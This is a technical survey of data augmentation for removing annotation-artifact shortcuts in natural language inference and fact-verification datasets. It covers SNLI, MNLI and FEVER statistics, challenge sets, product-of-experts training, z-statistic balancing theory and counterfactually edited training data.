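# Data augmentation for debiasing natural language inference and fact-verification models

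## The tasks, their datasets and the shortcuts models learn

Data augmentation adds new examples to a machine-learning model's training data. One of its uses is debiasing. A training set may contain an accidental pattern, such as a word that nearly always goes with one label, and a model can then score well by learning the pattern instead of the task. New examples that go against the pattern should make it less useful. The problem is clear in two closely related language tasks, natural language inference and fact verification, in which a model judges one text against another.

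In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the three labels for their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, but the premise doesn't mention a stick.

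Fact verification replaces the hypothesis with a claim and the premise with a passage of evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not give enough information. One Wikipedia sentence places the Rodney King riots in Los Angeles County, and another identifies that county as the most populous in the United States. Together they support the claim that the riots took place in the country's most populous county. A sentence naming Peter Yates as the director of the film *Bullitt* refutes the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed it. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not give enough information to judge the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. In FEVER's full task, the system must also find the evidence in Wikipedia. Debiasing studies mostly supply the evidence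 instead, which makes fact verification nearly the same task as natural language inference.

### How people wrote the data

Paid crowd workers wrote sentences to order for the large NLI datasets. For the Stanford corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, and showed them photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure for the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, with 387 annotators and 433,000 pairs. The premises came from ten genres of English, including fiction, government documents and telephone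 calls. The "matched" test set draws on the five genres that also appear in the training data, and the "mismatched" set draws on the other five.

In both SNLI and MNLI, the writer knew the label before writing the sentence, but some labels were still wrong. Four other people relabelled each pair in about a tenth of SNLI and in all of MNLI's development and test sets. The majority label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of the SNLI cases and 5.6% of the MNLI cases, and about 2% more had no majority label. Most training pairs were never checked this way. These rates are a useful baseline for judging examples that a language model writes to fit a requested label.

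A team of 50 trained annotators wrote and labelled FEVER's claims in separate steps. Some drew claims from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages and then altered them, for instance by paraphrasing, negating or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled the claims against Wikipedia. The finished dataset contains 185,445 claims, and when Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels. The alterations were the weak point. In trials, most annotators had difficulty negating a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this.

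A *spurious correlation* is a link between a simple feature and a label that holds in a dataset but is not part of the task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the name *annotation artifacts* to patterns that come from the way people wrote the text, and suggested that many come from working quickly. To contradict a caption, a worker can write that the person in it is sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. For a neutral sentence, a worker can add a purpose that the caption does not mention. For an entailed sentence, it is often enough to drop a detail or change "dog" to "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, since the example with the dogs already contains "animals", "outdoors" and the clause "to catch a stick".

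Some of the patterns almost determine the label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are labelled contradiction, as are 77.1% of those in MNLI. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of the claims containing "did not" in FEVER's training set are labelled refuted, although refuted claims make up only about a fifth of that set.

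A raw share like this misleads for rare words, because a word that occurs once always has a share of 100%. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

where w is a phrase and l a label. The logarithm grows as the label becomes more common with the phrase than it is overall, and the factor in front favours frequent phrases. For refuted claims "did not" came first, followed by "yet to", "does not" and "refused to". (The z-statistic, a later measure, counts how many standard errors a feature's label distribution lies from uniform.)

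"Bias" here means a label shortcut of this sort. Gururangan and colleagues note that SNLI also contains gender and racial stereotypes, which are called social bias.

### What one text gives away

The simplest way to measure artifacts is to train and test a classifier on only one of the two texts. A hypothesis-only classifier uses hypotheses without their premises, and a claim-only classifier uses claims without their evidence. If the labels depended on both texts, such a classifier could be little more accurate than one that always predicts the most common label. Any accuracy above that level measures how well the single text predicts the label.

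Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used InferSent, a neural sentence encoder. For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on the claims alone, and *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports the same test with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) ran a claim-only classifier on its own dataset, which has two labels, supported and refuted.

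| Dataset | Classifier that sees one text | Accuracy | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | fastText | 67.0% | 34.3% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SNLI | InferSent | 69.0% | 34.3% | Poliak and colleagues |
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | fastText | 53.9% / 52.3% | about 35% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | InferSent | 55.5% / 55.2% | about 35% | Poliak and colleagues |
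| FEVER, three labels | BERT | 61.7% | 33.3% | Schuster and colleagues |
| FEVER, two labels | RoBERTa | 79.1% | 50% | *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* |
| Fool Me Twice, two labels | claim-only classifier | 61.9% | about 50% | Eisenschlos and colleagues |

RoBERTa reached 88.9% on three-label FEVER when given both the claim and the evidence, and 61.5% when given the claim alone. It therefore achieved about half of its margin over chance without any evidence.

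A claim-only model could also succeed by using world knowledge, which would be less troubling. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training InferSent on FEVER claims, once with pretrained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so the knowledge in pretrained vectors explains little of the model's success.

Poliak and colleagues' comparison of ten NLI datasets suggests that human writers are the main source of the shortcuts, though not the only one. Their classifier scored twice the chance level on SNLI. On four datasets whose hypotheses came from automatic procedures or edits to existing sentences, it did no better than always guessing the most common label. But it beat that baseline by 21 points on a dataset that software had converted from linguistic annotations.

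### Challenge sets

A full model does not necessarily use a shortcut that the data contain. To test whether it does, researchers build challenge sets, on which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

The easiest way to build a harder test set is to filter the ordinary one. Gururangan and colleagues set apart the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, forming the subsets SNLI-hard and MNLI-hard. ESIM, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. Pretraining narrowed the gap but did not close it. In 2020, Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 82.7% on SNLI-hard, against 91.7% on the whole test set.

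Both subsets detect only shortcuts in the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which tests for a shortcut that involves both texts, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 10,000 examples for this assumption and for each of two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. Half of each set agrees with the assumption and half breaks it. On the half that breaks it, four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. The models had seen little evidence against the word-overlap assumption, since 2,158 MNLI training examples fit it and 261 contradict it.

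Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, point out that models can easily solve HANS if they are trained on similar examples. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a method works if the method never used such examples.

For fact verification, Schuster and colleagues built Symmetric FEVER by hand. For example, they might start with the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence describing Roth as English, then write a second pair in which both claim and evidence describe him as American. The evidence supports the claim in both pairs, and swapping the evidence between them gives two refuted pairs. Each claim then appears once with each label, so a classifier that sees only the claim can reach only 50% accuracy. BERT trained on FEVER scored 86.2% on the ordinary supported and refuted claims and 58.3% on the new pairs. The set has only 956 pairs,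 and one leading system had classified all of the original pairs correctly.

Adversarial FEVER originated in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019), which presents 65 rules for rewriting the most common claim patterns. Some rules keep the label, as when the false claim about *Bullitt* becomes "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". Others reverse it, producing negated claims that the evidence supports, such as "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The rewritten claims mislead models that rely on familiar phrasing or associate negation with refutation. The attacked systems lost between 11 and 29 percentage points.

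Eisenschlos and colleagues collected the 12,968 claims in Fool Me Twice through a game. Players wrote true or false claims from a Wikipedia page, and other players tried to spot the false one. Writers earned points when their opponents needed time and evidence to do so, which discouraged claims whose wording gave away the label. A model that sees only the claim reaches 61.9% accuracy, which suggests that the players avoided many giveaways but far from all.

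### The consistency score

A model with high accuracy can still fail on contrastive pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ by a small edit and have different labels. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset creators edit some test examples in this way and credit a model only when it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. The consistency score is the share of these groups that the model labels entirely correctly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) uses the same definition.

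Symmetric FEVER includes pairs of examples with the same claim but opposing evidence. A model that ignores the evidence gives the same answer to both examples in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on these pairs is 50% and its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both examples right, is zero. Random guessing would average 50% accuracy and 25% consistency. A model whose accuracy a is at least one half has a consistency between 2a − 1 and a. Consistency is lowest when the errors are spread over as many pairs as possible and highest when they fall in the same pairs. For example, a model with 80% accuracy can have any consistency from 60% to 80%.

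According to Gardner and colleagues, a low score on the test shows that a model has the wrong decision rule, but a high score does not prove that the rule is right, because no set of edits covers every neighbouring case.

### Re-weighting, product of experts and augmentation

Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting biased examples is problematic because the bias comes from how often a pattern appears with each label, not from any single example. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, would make the word a sign of entailment or neutrality. They suggested balancing the patterns across labels instead. Augmentation tries to do this by changing the data, while the two main alternatives leave the text unchanged and change how the model learns from it.

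*Example re-weighting* gives more influence to examples that go against the shortcut. Schuster and colleagues multiplied the loss on each training example i by 1 + α(i), choosing non-negative weights α to balance the labels that occur with each phrase. After re-weighting, refuted claims made up 35% of those containing "did not", down from 83%. BERT gained 3.3 points on the new Symmetric FEVER pairs and lost 1.6 on ordinary FEVER. As a simpler baseline, Clark and colleagues trained a bias-only model, which sees only the shortcut, and then weighted each example by one minus the probability that this model assigned to the correct label. Re-weighting needs at least a few training examples that break the pattern.

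*Product of experts* (PoE) trains the main model jointly with the bias-only model. In the version that Clark and colleagues set out, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

where p stands for the main model's probabilities over the labels and b for those of the bias-only model. Adding the logarithms multiplies the two probabilities label by label, and the softmax rescales the products so that they sum to one. Training computes the loss from p̂ but adjusts only the main model, which then works alone at test time.

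Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives every label one third. The combined prediction p̂ then equals the bias-only prediction b. If contradiction is correct, the loss is −log 0.90, about 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so training pushes the main model only slightly to learn the word. If entailment is correct, the loss is about 3.0, and training pushes the main model strongly to use whatever else in the two texts indicates entailment. With a claim-only model as b, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points for BERT on Symmetric FEVER.

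The formula assumes that, given the label, the biased feature is independent of the rest of the example. When Clark and colleagues broke this assumption in an artificial dataset, the main model overcorrected. It gave the label favored by the bias an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. The method also needs a good model of the bias. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021) argue in *CrossAug* that most such methods target one specific bias and tend to do poorly on test sets with other biases, which is part of their case for adding data.

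Augmentation takes three forms. In the first, a person or a program changes a few words in an existing example so that its label changes, and the edited example joins the original in the training set. In the second, a language model (the generator) writes whole new examples for the classifier that will learn the task (the task model). The third also uses a generator, but adds a filter that rejects new examples that would strengthen a measured link between features and labels.

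Automatic edits risk *label noise*, meaning labels that do not match what the text says. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2020 that it is very hard to automate edits that change the correct label, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. Newly written examples carry the same risk, and they may also repeat biases from the generator's training data. For example, a generator that learned from SNLI may have learned that dataset's use of "nobody". Filtering against a bias measure can reduce this second risk for the features it measures, but it does not check whether the labels are right.

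## Theory: what added examples must do to remove a correlation

Before adding examples to break correlations, a researcher has to decide which correlations should go. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, gave the most sweeping answer: in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no feature, taken alone, makes one label more likely than another. With two labels this means

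p(y | x) = 1/2 for every feature x,

where a feature is usually the presence of one word. The label then depends entirely on how the words combine.

For NLI the assumption is easy to accept, since "cat" or "sleeping" in a hypothesis should not determine whether the premise contradicts it. Gardner and colleagues also apply it to sentiment analysis, which is more contentious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences. They grant that a system built only to sort reviews may as well use the word, but argue that a test of language understanding shouldn't reward doing so.

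### How biased writing produces a correlation

Gardner and colleagues model how human habits distort a dataset. In their model, a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. If an example contains a certain word and has label 0, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. This is meant to approximate how habits such as writing "nobody" in contradictions affect the data, not to describe how writers think.

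Half of the drawn examples that contain the word have label 1, and the writer keeps all of them. The other half have label 0, and the writer keeps a share 1 − r. Among the surviving examples with the word, the share with label 1 is therefore

p(y = 1 | x) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 50% when r is 0 and approaches 100% as r approaches 1. At r = 0.8 it is 83%.

Collecting more data from the same writers does not remove the bias. The variance of the observed share is (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n) for n occurrences of the word, so a larger sample only brings the share closer to the biased value. (The paper prints this variance with an extra square, which does not affect the argument.) Recruiting more writers helps if their habits differ, because opposite biases partly cancel, but it does not remove biases they share, such as those that come from the instructions. By the same reasoning,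 a thousand examples from one generator may all have the same bias.

### The z-statistic

The model leads to a test for artifacts. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected without bias: 1/2 for two labels, 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is the standard error of the observed share.

Gardner and colleagues computed z for all 28,000 words in SNLI. To avoid flagging words by chance, they divided a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction), which puts the cutoff at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times crosses it only if at least 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. The test therefore picks out very common words that are only slightly correlated with a label, which rankings by raw share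 miss. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

Models do learn these slight correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an SNLI-trained ALBERT model, a compact relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the experiment shows how strongly the model associates a word on its own with a label, not how it treats the word in a full sentence.

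With two labels, the formula reduces to the difference between the two counts, divided by √n, so the effect of added data is easy to calculate. For example, a word with r = 0.8 that occurs 1,000 times appears 833 times with one label and 167 times with the other.

| Added examples containing the word | Total occurrences | Share with the favoured label | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 83% | 21 |
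| 1,000, half with each label | 2,000 | 67% | 15 |
| 16,700, half with each label | 17,700 | 52% | 5 |
| 475, all with the other label | 1,475 | 56% | 5 |
| 666, all with the other label | 1,666 | 50% | 0 |

Adding balanced examples dilutes the excess of 666 but doesn't reduce it. Getting below the cutoff this way takes about 35 times as many examples as adding only those with the under-represented label. A generator that produces perfectly unbiased text would therefore do little to correct a strongly biased dataset. The added examples have to be biased in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the original counts. Filters that accept or reject generated examples according to z use this principle.

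Deleting examples would also lower z, but Gardner and colleagues warn that this could remove almost every occurrence of a word as strongly correlated with one label as "nobody".

### Editing existing examples

Gardner and colleagues also analysed a procedure that picks a random example from the biased dataset, changes some words and has a person label the result. Two probabilities describe the procedure for a given word, both taken over the edited texts that contain it. The *edit sensitivity* s is the probability that the edit changed the label, and e is the probability that the edit added the word to a text that lacked it.

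Their Proposition 1 states that the word is balanced across labels in the edited texts if and only if r = 0, s = 1/2 or e = 1. The proof amounts to tracking the original label. If the word was already in the text, the original label was 1 with probability 1/(2 − r). If the edit inserted the word, that probability was 1/2. The edit then reverses the label with probability s. Rearranging the result gives the remaining deviation from an even split:

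p(edited label = 1 | x) − 1/2 = (1 − e)(1 − 2s) · r/(2(2 − r)).

The product is zero when any of its factors is zero. But r = 0 means the data had no bias to begin with, and e = 1 for every word would require each edited text to consist entirely of new words. In practice, that leaves s = 1/2, so editors should change the label about half the time.

The proof assumes that the features, insertions and label changes are independent. Gardner and colleagues call these assumptions very strong and say human edits cannot realistically meet them. Suppose an editor turns entailments into contradictions by inserting "not". If every "not" is new, e = 1 and the formula predicts balance, but every example containing "not" is now a contradiction. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the proposition as a guideline. They recommend changing the label about half the time, keeping those changes unrelated to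 the choice of words, and monitoring z as the data come in.

They checked the guideline on edited examples from the contrast-set project of 2020. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, the median edit sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were significantly correlated with a label, but almost none in the edited questions were. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, so the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had artifacts much like those of the originals. Both results fit the proposition, but two datasets are a small test, and neither is for NLI.

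Proposition 1 covers only the edited texts, but augmentation usually trains on originals and edits together, which changes the advice. For the word with r = 0.8, if 1,000 edits all keep the word and change the label half the time, the edits are balanced, but the combined data still have a share of 67%, as in the table. If they change the label every time, the edits have a share of 17%, the reverse of the original bias, and the combined share is exactly 50%. For a word that the edits don't touch, always changing the label therefore works better than changing it half the time.

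But this balances every untouched word, including those that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise about two children eating pizza. An editor turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". In this pair, only the verb predicts the label. A simple word-counting classifier would give "two" no weight, so it would miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children.

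Joshi and He analyzed the effect of incomplete edits in a linear model with normally distributed features. If edits change all the genuine features (those that determine the label), the trained model correctly ignores the spurious ones. If edits change only some of the genuine features, the model can't distinguish the rest from spurious ones. When the genuine and spurious features are equally informative overall, augmentation makes the model worse than no augmentation if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by squared length. Text edits have no such exact threshold, but the analysis gives a reason to vary the kinds of edit as well as balance the labels.

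### Balance does not make labels correct

The z-statistic uses the words in each example and its assigned label, regardless of whether that label is correct, so it cannot detect label noise.

In the table, adding 666 examples with the other label brings z to zero. If 30% of the added labels are wrong because an automatic edit failed to change the meaning, the recorded labels still split 833 to 833 and z is still zero. But the correct labels split about 1,033 to 633, so the favoured label's true share is 62%. In the extreme case, where every label in a dataset is assigned at random, every word would have a z near zero, but a model could learn nothing about the task from the data. Gardner and colleagues' editing procedure avoids this problem because a person labels each edited text. Automatic methods that skip this step need a separate check that the labels are correct.

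Wrong labels can also strengthen the shortcut itself. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied linear classifiers with more parameters than training examples, which can fit any training set perfectly. Such a classifier can learn the features that matter and memorise the mislabelled examples. Or it can learn the shortcut and memorise every example that the shortcut gets wrong. Training tends towards the solution with smaller weights, and with high probability this is the shortcut if

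‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

The left side is the extra weight that the genuine features need compared with the shortcut. The right side is the extra memorising that the shortcut requires, where n is the number of examples, γ the share that follow the shortcut, η the share with wrong labels and C the average weight needed to memorise one example. With 10,000 examples of which 90% follow the shortcut, the right side is 1,000C if all labels are correct. If 20% are wrong, it falls to 600C, so the counter-examples lose two-fifths of their effect.

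The theorem assumes that errors are spread evenly over the data, but augmentation concentrates them in the new examples, so the exact factor does not apply. The effect may also be smaller in practice. When Qiao and Low added label noise to real benchmarks, methods that resist noise in theory did not clearly outperform ordinary training.

### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner and colleagues' premise for the sake of argument and reason that if single words can mislead a model, so can pairs of words. Their example is a training set of four reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains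 "very good".

Balancing the pairs as well would not solve the problem, because it can remove what the model is supposed to learn. Consider the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output depends on both inputs together, so neither predicts it alone. If the pairs were balanced, each combination of inputs would occur equally often with both outputs, and the model would have nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps the useful ones.

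Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a level would be desirable. Readers fill gaps in a text with default assumptions, such as who the current president is or that people like receiving gifts. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but training on data that balanced them away would leave a model without defaults to use when a text leaves something out. They make an exception for social biases, which they want models to unlearn.

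This part of the objection has less force for NLI and fact verification than for question answering. A fact-verification example comes with its evidence, and a model that labels a familiar claim as supported without using that evidence is not doing the task. But some correlations between the two texts reflect knowledge the model needs. "Dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis predict entailment because dogs are animals, and balancing that pair would remove this knowledge. The case for balancing is therefore much stronger for words in one text than for combinations across both.

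Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Their suggestions include collecting examples rich in negation, sarcasm and metaphor, letting models abstain when the text is ambiguous, and replacing large training sets with a handful of examples. Collecting examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor is also a form of augmentation, but it aims to teach a construction rather than equalise counts.

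Experiments on images illustrate the problem of removing one cue's correlation with the answer but leaving another's. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, after adding coloured noise that correlated with the answer. Balancing colour against the answer raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of answer and colour from 38% to 84%. When the images also contained a green cross whose position correlated with the answer, and the researchers balanced only the colour, accuracy for the worst group was 56%.

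In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, a follow-up to the 2022 paper, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that balancing makes subtle biases harder to study because they remain in the data unseen. They propose instead to evaluate models by training them on examples that fit a bias and testing them on examples that break it. Across four datasets, including MNLI, this lowered accuracy by an average of 10 to 32 points, depending on how they identified the biased examples. Putting a small number of counter-examples back into the training data helped greatly, but further gains required far more, which suggests that augmentation has diminishing returns.

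### Choosing which correlations to break

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the premise that all single-word correlations have the same status and distinguishes two properties. A word is *informative* if its presence changes the probabilities of the labels. A label is *invariant* to a word if replacing that word would not change the correct label. Gardner and colleagues' criterion concerns only informativeness. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither property determines the other.

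In the grammar, each sentence names a food and gives an opinion of it. Pizza gets a positive opinion with probability (1 + α)/2 and sushi with probability (1 − α)/2. At α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive. The correlation is therefore spurious in the usual sense, and it would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

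Negation provides the opposite case. A positive sentence uses a plain verb with a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb with an unfavourable one ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence uses a plain verb with an unfavourable adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a favourable one. The verb is uninformative about sentiment only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ = β₋ = 1/2, so that half of all opinions are negated. Even then, changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment. Real language would have to meet far more such conditions, and Eisenstein concludes that data in which every word is uninformative would be "vanishingly rare".

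A large z is a reason to examine a word, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether to remove the word's correlation with the label. Augmentation can then enforce the chosen invariance, for instance by swapping the foods and keeping the labels.

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which added examples remove a correlation. Its main case is predicting a diagnosis from clinical notes when certain caregivers see certain kinds of patient, so that writing style predicts the diagnosis. If every note were rewritten in every caregiver's style, with its diagnosis unchanged, the best classifier for the resulting data would not depend on style, and its accuracy would stay the same however the link between caregiver and diagnosis changed. This guarantee requires accurate rewrites. A language model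 imitating a caregiver who always records blood pressure might invent a reading, and the note would then describe a different patient. Feder and colleagues reduce that risk by giving the model the patient's other records.

Eisenstein observes that negation in NLI is harder to classify. It was one of the artifacts that started this research, yet the label does depend on it. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) replied to all three papers by dividing spurious features into two kinds. Irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, never affect the correct label. Necessary features, such as negation and word overlap in NLI, affect the label but cannot determine it alone. A model should ignore the director's name but must use negation together with the rest of the sentence.

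Joshi and colleagues tested how balancing labels affects irrelevant and necessary features, using MNLI and RoBERTa-large. As an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses. For a necessary one, they compared examples with high and low word overlap. In both cases they balanced the labels within each group, then trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Accuracy was similar across groups for the punctuation, but models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. The two overlap groups require different knowledge. For example, recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" does not help a model infer that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

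Training on only one group is harsher than augmentation, which normally keeps both. Still, the experiment shows that balancing the counts does not teach a model skills it lacks. For necessary features, the added examples must include enough of the rare patterns for a model to learn them, such as double negation or two sentences that share all their words but differ in meaning. In a more extreme case from Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiments, the colour depended on both the answer and the nuisance factor, and balancing left accuracy for the worst group at zero.

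A correlation in the data matters only if the model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether classifiers use ten patterns that correlate with labels in MNLI. They had a language model edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pattern multiplies the odds of its label by ten. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits left the correct label unchanged. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the effect measured for each pattern is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

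The same test is relevant to the dispute over "amazing". In two sentiment datasets, Ravuru and Srivastava found 13 strongly correlated word patterns that were common enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. This supports Eisenstein's view that a correlation with sentiment words differs from an artifact. It does not settle Gardner and colleagues' concern, because an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other favourable wording. Testing whether the model would understand "not amazing" requires edits that change the label.

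## Training experiments with examples edited by people

A person who edits a sentence to change its correct label can read the result and judge whether the new label fits. *CORE* (2022), which presents an automatic editing system, calls human-edited data "generally noise-free", in contrast to its own. Human edits are therefore a good first test of augmentation. Wrong labels may be the cause when generated examples fail to help a model, but if human edits fail to help after other people have checked their labels, the cause is more likely to be what the editors changed or how the researchers tested the model.

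### Editing SNLI

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) built the dataset used in most of these experiments in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI and hired workers on Mechanical Turk to edit them. Each edit had to make a given new label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one task, workers rewrote the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have. A second task did the same for the premise, leaving the hypothesis unchanged, so each original pair gained four edited versions.

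For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", an editor turned the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" into the contradiction "Students are on the soccer field". Another edit changed the premise instead. The original premise described a man standing on a river bank, and the hypothesis "He is fishing" was neutral. The editor added that the man had "only a camera", which made the hypothesis a contradiction.

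Three other workers judged each edited pair. Kaushik and colleagues accepted unanimous verdicts and decided the rest themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set contains 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits. The researchers trained BERT on different parts of this set and measured its accuracy on original pairs, pairs with edited premises and pairs with edited hypotheses.

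| Training data | Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Edited premises | 3,300 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| Edited hypotheses | 3,300 | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Both kinds of edit | 6,600 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Originals and both kinds of edit | 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Original SNLI | 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
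| Original SNLI | 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

In a training set of 8,300 pairs, replacing some ordinary examples with edited ones raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and 3.5 points on edited hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on ordinary SNLI. On edited premises, a model trained on this mixture was more accurate than one trained on the full SNLI training set, which is 60 times as large.

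The edited premises are so hard for ordinary models because a hypothesis shortcut does worse than guessing on them. Each hypothesis appears twice in that test set, with the two labels it did not have originally. A classifier that ignores the premise gives the same answer both times, so it gets both pairs wrong if that answer is the original label and exactly one right otherwise. Such a classifier with accuracy a on the originals should therefore score about (1 − a)/2 on the edited premises. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier, trained on all of SNLI, scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on the edited premises, close to the predicted 15.5%.

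The same design makes it harder for a model to learn to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Of the five versions of each pair, three share a hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis can't predict which label is correct among those three. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only classifier on the mixture of original and edited pairs, it scored 44.0% on original pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Always guessing the most common label would score 34.7%.

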